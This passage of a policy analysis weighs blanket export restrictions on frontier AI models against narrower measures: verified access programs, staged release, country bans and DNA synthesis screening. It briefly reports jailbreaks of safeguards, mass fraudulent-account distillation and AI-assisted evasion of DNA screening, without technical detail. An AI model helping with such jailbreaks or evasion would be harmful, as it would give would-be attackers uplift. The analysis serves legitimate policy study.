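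Since then Anthropic has created the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Each program relaxes only the safeguards that get in the way of its members' work. A vaccine researcher in the life-sciences program can ask Mythos 5.1 about virology, but the model still won't help her break into a computer network. By November approved organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the same programs, and security teams could also apply for advanced cyber functions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

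OpenAI made a similar division in September. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. It planned to widen access through a program called Daybreak.

For the reserved functions, this protects against small groups better than a nationality rule does. An amateur is unlikely to pass as a vaccine institute, whether in Ohio or Lyon, and a real institute keeps its access wherever it is. With a few hundred customers, a developer can also investigate each case of unusual behaviour, which it can't do for millions of subscribers.

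The restricted version earns less because it has so few buyers. Price doesn't explain the shortage, since Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens generated, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1. If the public version satisfies most customers, the developer loses only the extra money that excluded biologists and security companies would have paid for the restricted one. The loss grows if a foreign rival sells them the same functions without requiring an application.

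An approved organisation can still employ a dangerous person. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked at the kind of laboratory that a biodefence program would admit. Criminals or spies can also take over an approved user's account, which is presumably one reason for the security requirements. Restricting who may use a model also does not protect its weights from theft.

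### Identity checks and foreign institutions

A developer must know who its users are to run access tiers. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq reports that after the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the company might store a scan of a government document, a photo or video of the user, and measurements of the face, depending on the verification method. That is a lot of personal data to require for routine tasks, and users couldn't replace their facial data if it leaked. A developer could limit the burden by checking only users who want restricted functions.

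An identity check also does not reveal what someone intends. A first-time attacker with a valid passport passes, while a refugee without documents may fail. Developers therefore need evidence about a person's employer and work for professional tiers, which takes longer to verify than a passport.

Nationality checks would also let the developer comply with the next export order by cutting off only foreign nationals. A government might be more willing to impose such an order, and to keep it in force, if it no longer affected American customers.

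Vetting is harder across borders. A company can check a well-known American hospital against public registers and ask American officials if it has doubts. It may have no comparable source for a private laboratory in a country where it has no staff. Anthropic has not named the organisations it added in June, so others can't learn what it takes to qualify by looking at who did.

Officials could start from an existing list of trusted countries, which for biology might be the members of the Australia Group. But Brazil is not a member, so the Butantan Institute in São Paulo, one of Latin America's main vaccine producers, would be at a disadvantage compared with laboratories in member countries. Judging each institution separately would be fairer but much slower. Officials would also have to decide how to treat a university in a friendly country that has research partners in China.

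So far the caution has restricted foreigners' access most. Before the June order, Mythos Preview was available to organisations in at least 15 countries. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two months after Lutnick withdrew the order, only American organisations could use the model, and the company was still discussing foreign partners with the government. On its November page about Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mentions only "vetted organizations" and does not give their countries.

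### Staged release after government testing

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. It expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit, according to the analysis on Mondaq. The order focuses on advanced cyber abilities, though it also mentions other national-security concerns, and it calls for criteria to identify the "covered frontier models" that deserve review.

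Testing before release lets specialists find weak safeguards while they are still easy for the developer to fix. Everyone else, including attackers inside the United States, has to wait for access. In the next stage, a few trusted partners use the model before the public does, as they did with GPT-5.6 in June while officials examined security concerns.

The commercial drawback of a 30-day review is the delay, which uses up about a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight models, or an eighth of an eight-month one. Foreign and American customers wait equally long, so a buyer in Warsaw has less reason to see American suppliers as unreliable than after a sudden cut-off, but only if the wait has a known end.

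Previewing a model with the government does not rule out later restrictions. Anthropic showed Fable 5 to the government before launch and worked with it to reduce the risks, but the export order still followed. Testers will always miss some jailbreaks, since millions of users try far more prompts than any review team can. A developer that passes the review therefore needs to know what will happen when somebody finds a flaw afterwards, and the order of 2 June does not appear to cover this.

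It is hard to judge how the framework has worked since August, because it was still unpublished in October and there seems to be no official count of the models agencies have reviewed or the changes they requested. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 in September, it described outside tests of the cyber safeguards and a biology access program run with the government, but did not mention a review under the framework. Officials and developers are evidently cooperating, but outsiders can't tell whether this has stopped or delayed anything dangerous.

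The criteria may also fail to cover biology. If they measure only hacking ability, a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at virology could go unreviewed.

### Limits by country

AI companies already refuse customers from some countries voluntarily. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its API in July 2024. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other places it does not serve. It has estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, which was a large sum for the company in 2025 but is less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue in October 2026.

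These bans respond to rival states and the companies under their influence. They also make distillation harder but don't prevent it. In February 2026, five months after tightening its rules, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. A ban gives Anthropic grounds to close fraudulent accounts, but it can do so only after finding them. With Fable 5.1, it closed off one well-known distillation technique for new accounts on its API.

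Against small groups, a country ban does even less than a rule against all foreigners, because it leaves out attackers in every permitted country.

Governments can make narrower bans than these. BIS's Entity List identifies foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) opposed a plan to add dozens of AI companies to the list, many of them without clear military ties. It called for rules that sort models by risk and intended use, so that tools for medicine or disaster response could be exported freely while military and surveillance systems faced strict limits.

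His proposal works for specialised systems, but a frontier model is harder to classify because it helps with medicine, surveillance and weapons. The government could not give Fable 5 one intended use, so it would have to rely on the developer to sort requests and customers, as Anthropic's classifiers and verification programs already do.

### Screening DNA orders

Some protection against biological attacks doesn't depend on AI companies. Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it chemically. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

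DNA screening applies no matter which model the customer used, even an open-weight one with its safeguards removed, and it also covers Americans. AI developers lose no sales, and the DNA companies pay for the checks. Screening does not help against cyberattacks, so it could not have addressed the concern behind the June order.

The checks are uneven. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily, say they represent about 80 per cent of world capacity, which leaves an attacker other suppliers to try. A 2024 US framework covered only purchases made with federal research money, and President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. Companies that screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised pieces of a dangerous virus.

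AI may make DNA screening harder. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Anthropic's biological risk tests include whether its models can help someone evade DNA screening, though Cremieux's guest author complains that nobody outside the company can see how that test works.

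Screening DNA orders would not stop a state that can make DNA in its own laboratories, or an attacker who gets a pathogen some other way. But a well-run screening system would still be an obstacle for a small group without those means, even after a foreign model matches the best American one.

### The options compared

The table compares these measures with a blanket export restriction. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and assume that nobody has stolen the weights.

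| Option | Small-group misuse | State rivals | Domestic attackers | Foreign sales | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket export restriction | Shuts out foreigners until a foreign model catches up | Hinders open use and distillation | No effect | All lost for the restricted model | Quick to order; needs identity checks to spare Americans |
| Safeguarded public version | Strong while the filters hold | Some obstacle to distillation | Same protection as against foreigners | Mostly kept, except in professional biology and some security work | In use; precision still improving |
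| Tiered access | Strong for the reserved functions, except against insiders | Fewer accounts to infiltrate | Covered | Limited to vetted customers | In use; vetting foreign institutions is slow |
| Staged release after testing | Finds some flaws before attackers can | Delay of weeks | Covered | Postponed by weeks | In use; voluntary, with unpublished terms |
| Limits by country | Very little | Raises the cost of access | No effect | Lost only in the banned countries | In use; false accounts get through |
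| DNA synthesis screening | Useful whichever model the attacker has; biology only | Very little | Covered | No loss for AI developers | In use; patchy coverage and some missed orders |

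## Is a blanket restriction the only way to stop misuse, even at the cost of market share?

A defender of a blanket restriction can admit that it drives away foreign customers and still support it. If a model could help someone kill a million people, preventing that may be worth a few billion dollars in lost subscriptions. Much of the criticism of the June 2026 order is about trade and trust, and it could be correct even if a restriction does prevent attacks.

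### The argument

The case for a restriction rests on five premises:

1. The model gives serious uplift towards mass harm.
2. Its safeguards will sometimes fail.
3. Selective access leaks, because approved organisations can employ dangerous people or lose control of their accounts.
4. No comparable model is freely available.
5. The expected harm avoided outweighs the sales lost.

If all five hold, the government should withhold the model and accept the loss of market share.

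The first four premises have nothing to do with sales. The fifth already includes lost sales as a cost, so showing that a restriction reduces sales doesn't refute that premise. A critic has to show that the loss is larger than the harm avoided. If a restriction halved Anthropic's foreign revenue, it would have failed to keep American AI dominant, but it might still have prevented an epidemic.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying technology to rivals has not kept the United States ahead, and that Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of chip controls. But they concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed, and that this risk could justify export controls.

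### Uplift and failing safeguards

In June 2026 the first premise was about hacking, and no official published an estimate of how many people might die if Fable 5's safeguards failed. The White House's concern about cybersecurity was also the reported reason for limiting GPT-5.6, though OpenAI said the model had improved in both biology and hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

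A biological version of the argument needs its own evidence, and Righetti (2025) sets a definite standard for it in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He models how the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would change if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them write attack plans that experts rate as satisfactory. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found nothing close to that, and nobody has published a similar trial with newer ones.

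Even a large uplift in laboratory skill might not raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the trial's results. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, that likelihood would about double. Presumably they expected motive and the later steps of an attack to remain obstacles.

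The second premise is almost certainly true. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that no usable language model can be free of weaknesses. The same is true of every hosted model, so if the possibility of failure justified a ban, the government would also have to withdraw GPT-5.5. Officials need to know how often the safeguards fail, how long each failure lasts and how much it helps someone misuse the model.

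David Sacks and Mowshowitz disagreed about this in June. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Sacks warned that if Fable's guardrails fail, "you've exposed Mythos" to people who shouldn't have it. Mowshowitz replied that the reported jailbreak added nothing to what an attacker could do with GPT-5.5. On the published evidence, Mowshowitz has the better case, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Sacks's worry would be more persuasive in biology, where a few answers may be enough for an attacker.

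According to Sacks, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and it hoped to lift the control as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He did not claim that a ban was the only remedy, and the order was a way to get a narrower one. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter.

### Leaks and free substitutes

Righetti's model gives some support to the third premise. He assumes that a laboratory biology PhD is ten times as likely as a science or engineering graduate to try to make an epidemic virus in a given year (0.3 versus 0.03 per million people). Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. A program that gives vetted biologists a fuller version of an AI model therefore admits the group most likely to attempt an attack.

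The same model also shows why vetting is worthwhile. With the AI help that Righetti describes, the number of people who could make such a virus without being stopped rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. He counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, so more than four-fifths of the additional people must come from outside that group. A vetting program would turn most of them away. Some people would get past it, but it would remove most of the new danger.

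The fourth premise is true for only about four to eight months on current estimates, though Chinese policy could lengthen that period. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft, published on 16 October, that would add 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to China's export-control list. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately.

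If the final rules stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their best models, a restriction on American models could work for longer. But ChinaTalk cautions that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, and people will keep using the copies they have already downloaded. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also observes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

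### The published case on biological grounds

Nobody appears to have published a full defence of withholding a hosted model because of biological risk. The most developed case for keeping dangerous biological abilities out of circulation is about open-weight models. It appears in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay published after Claude Opus 4 launched in 2025.

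The essay estimates that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19. Valuing each death at $1 million to $10 million gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The writer doubts that open weights bring everyday benefits on that scale.

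Even so, the essay advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against publishing model weights. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and the writer thinks this reduces the larger danger of humans losing control of AI. A reader who thinks that danger is small, or that open models do little for safety research, could use the same figures to argue for keeping weights closed.

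The estimate is much less useful to someone who wants to ban a hosted model, because hosted access is the safe alternative in its comparison. It compares a world with dangerous open-weight models to one in which developers keep the weights and run good safeguards.

Righetti's central estimate is lower. If AI met his standard and nobody took countermeasures, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. He concludes that such a model would probably need "targeted mitigations", and he does not call for a ban.

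### A break-even calculation

The fifth premise needs numbers, and nobody has reliable ones. The figures below are invented and serve only to show which assumptions matter.

Suppose an attack would kill one million people. At $10 million for each death, roughly what US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the harm is $10 trillion. Suppose too that a restriction costs American developers $20 billion a year, a little less than Anthropic alone would lose from a permanent ban on foreign customers at its recent rate of sales. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by

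$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.2 percentage points

A cut from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be enough. So far the defender of a restriction seems to win easily.

But the protection may not last. If the restriction removes the whole of a 1 per cent yearly risk, but only for the six months until an open-weight model catches up, the gain is

1% × ½ year × $10 trillion = $50 billion

If half of the risk comes from Americans, whom an export restriction doesn't cover, the gain falls to $25 billion. Foreign buyers who fear another cut-off may stay away for three years, which would cost $60 billion.

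| Protection over six months | Value of deaths avoided | Sales lost if buyers return after six months | Sales lost if buyers stay away for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers covered | $50 billion | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Only foreign attackers covered, half the risk | $25 billion | $10 billion | $60 billion |

The result reverses because the protection ends after six months but the commercial damage continues. When the restriction covers all attackers, it is worthwhile if sales recover within 30 months. If Americans pose half the risk, sales must recover within 15 months.

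The timing of a restriction may make it more costly to developers than the table suggests. Dean Ball points out, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A restriction protects people only during those same months, so losing six months of sales could cost developers more than half of a normal year's revenue.

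Calculations like these have serious limits. Lost revenue is a poor measure of what the country loses, since a developer with fewer customers also spends less on serving them, and it leaves out what foreign buyers lose. The estimates of harm vary so widely that they can support either side. Righetti gives a range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year for a world with the AI help he describes, or $12 billion to about $3 trillion at the value per life used here. Many officials would also pay more than the average loss to avoid an irreversible disaster, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim, and that would favour a restriction.

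The calculation also counts removing the whole 1 per cent as a benefit of the restriction, which assumes that nothing else would reduce the risk. The claim that a restriction is the only way to stop misuse depends on that assumption.

### What "the only way" would require

A blanket restriction cannot be the only way to stop misuse unless it covers everyone who might attack and nothing narrower works nearly as well.

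A blanket export restriction fails the first condition if domestic attackers matter, because Americans still have access to the model. The argument then requires withholding the model from everyone. In the example, this brings the gain back up to $50 billion, but it also adds about $20 billion in lost domestic sales over the six months if Americans buy twice as much as foreigners, as Anthropic's sales suggest.

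GPT-5.6 was briefly withheld in this way. Steptoe reports that OpenAI launched the most capable version to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, with no public list and no way to apply. Most Americans were shut out along with foreigners.

The best evidence on the second condition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a survey of 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The second estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

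On those figures, the narrower measures remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Adding a restriction could remove at most the remaining 0.1 point. In the break-even example, removing that 0.1 point is worth $5 billion over six months, less than the $10 billion in sales lost even if every buyer comes back immediately.

However, the forecasts assume a package of measures that includes DNA screening laws in the major economies and a requirement that frontier developers keep their weights closed, neither of which exists today. A defender of a restriction can fairly say that the government has to act under current conditions. But a restriction on American models would not substitute for closed weights elsewhere, because it would also stop working once someone published a comparable model.

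The forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI. Most of them did not expect a model to match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Their figures are not fully independent of Righetti's, because he worked on the survey (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Still, for a blanket restriction to be the only way to stop misuse, it would have to be far more effective than the forecasters' package, or the package would have to be far weaker than they thought.

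A blanket restriction might be the only way to stop misuse if a model offered a route to mass harm that needed no screened materials, worked quickly and gave the police little to notice. Checks on suppliers would then be useless, and a single failure of the safeguards might be enough to allow an attack. Even then, the restriction could protect people only if nobody else had published an equivalent model. The exercises that Anthropic published in June 2026 showed no such route, and every team's attack plan had critical gaps.

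### Whether selling widely reduces misuse

Selling American models widely may prevent some attacks. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that when a government blocks foreign customers, they turn to competitors instead. He is writing about legitimate customers, but would-be attackers can also switch, and once they download a model, nobody monitors how they use it.

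Nobody seems to have measured this effect. An invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose 100 people abroad want help with an attack. While the American model is on sale, 70 of them try it and 30 use an unprotected open-weight model. The safeguards let through 2 per cent of those who try the American model, and the rest give up. Full help from the American model gives a person a 5 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, and the weaker open model gives 1 per cent. The expected number of attacks is

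with sales: 70 × 2% × 5% + 30 × 1% = 0.37

under a ban: 100 × 1% = 1

The ban nearly triples the number of attacks, but only because the people whom the safeguards stop were assumed to give up. If they all turn to the open-weight model, selling the American model leads to about 1.06 attacks, slightly more than under the ban. To reduce attacks, monitoring therefore has to catch or discourage people, since refusing their requests achieves very little. A careful attacker will probably avoid the monitored model from the start, so monitoring helps mainly against impulsive or careless ones.

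But Sacks worries that guardrails could fail, and one severe failure could outweigh all the attacks that monitoring prevents. If someone published a universal jailbreak and all 70 people used it before the developer noticed, the expected number of attacks would rise to 3.8. Even if blocked users always give up, selling the model is safer than banning it only while the chance of such a failure is below about 18 per cent. If attacks planned with the better model would also kill ten times as many people, the ban is just as safe as selling the model even if such a failure never happens.

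Both sides could be right about different threats. Cyberattacks are frequent, many attackers are opportunists, and wide access also lets defenders find flaws first. A biological attack is very rare and could be far more deadly, so an average over many small incidents is a poor way to judge that risk. The reply is strongest for a model that clearly helps with such an attack, and much weaker for a model like Fable 5 if the June jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed.

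### Two targets and two instruments

In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out that a government with two independent targets generally needs at least two independent policy tools. For example, a government that wants particular rates of inflation and unemployment will not usually get both by changing interest rates alone. The interest rate that produces the right inflation also fixes unemployment, probably at the wrong level. A second tool, such as public spending, can correct unemployment.

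For AI models, let x be the strictness of the access rules and z the amount of government support for exports. In a simple version,

misuse = a·x + b·z

market share = c·x + d·z

where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers that measure the strength of each effect. If officials can change only x, they can reach their target for misuse and must accept the market share that results. If they can change both, they can reach any pair of targets as long as a·d and b·c are different, which means that the two tools do not affect the two results in the same proportions.

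The rule applies only partly to AI policy. It concerns exact targets, but officials want as little misuse and as much market share as they can get, and they can choose a compromise between the two with one tool. The rule also does not imply that the goals conflict. Reliable safeguards might both reduce misuse and reassure foreign buyers.

Tinbergen also requires the instruments to be independent, and a blanket restriction violates that requirement. The American AI Exports Program can offer foreign buyers loans and feasibility studies, but if those buyers aren't allowed to use a model, export support has no effect on its foreign sales. In that case d is zero, and the access rule again determines both results. Safeguards and DNA screening still allow export support to increase foreign sales.

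The economist Robert Mundell later added that a government should use each policy tool for the goal it affects most, relative to its effect on other goals. By that standard, a nationality rule is badly suited to preventing biological attacks by small groups, because it greatly affects foreign sales but does not restrict American attackers.

Preventing misuse also involves two goals, because small groups and rival states pose different problems. Market share is a third goal, and each needs its own tool. Safeguards and screening are for small groups, limits on chips and secure storage of weights are for rival states, and export support is for market share. The government already divides its policies in a similar way. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts only access to chips, while the exports program promotes sales.

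### Where the commentators disagree

Hardly anyone in this debate accepts or rejects the whole argument. Most accept that some models are dangerous and disagree about what follows.

Ball called the June order "cartoonish", but in an interview with Wiblin he described the use of AI for bioweapon research as "a real threat model, obviously". His main objection is economic. Developers have a few months to recover their costs, and companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he also argued in July that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. By then he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which would gain from both open foreign markets and fewer free competitors.

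Mowshowitz objects mostly to the method. He thought that issuing an order without warning showed either malice or a deep misunderstanding of jailbreaks. He would have found the policy at least coherent if the government had also been tightening its chip controls, but it was relaxing them. In his later post, *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, he complains that a developer now needs informal approval from several parts of the government before releasing a model.

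Froman thinks the two goals conflict because the United States wants allies to build on its technology but has reason to hesitate before sharing its most powerful models. He thinks the government will decide which models are too dangerous, and that it needs legislation to do so properly. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* takes a similar view of an earlier White House intervention over Mythos. It argues that private companies should not decide alone, but that the government was acting without specific authority or clear thresholds.

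Jamison thinks the fifth premise is false for ordinary foreign customers, because more users make a model better and attract more tools and expertise to it. He accepts restrictions on abilities with clear military uses and on hostile governments. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that access limits may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. That objection is stronger for cyberattacks, which better-maintained computers can withstand, than for a new pathogen.

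Some people want stricter limits than the June order. In a June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Andrea Miotti has proposed an international treaty to ban superintelligence, which Froman calls "rather draconian". Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, favours managed access to biological models and data, ranging from free access for some types to the strictest protections for the riskiest. None of these proposals depends on the user's nationality, and Amodei's tests and Miotti's treaty would bind American developers even if they had no foreign customers.
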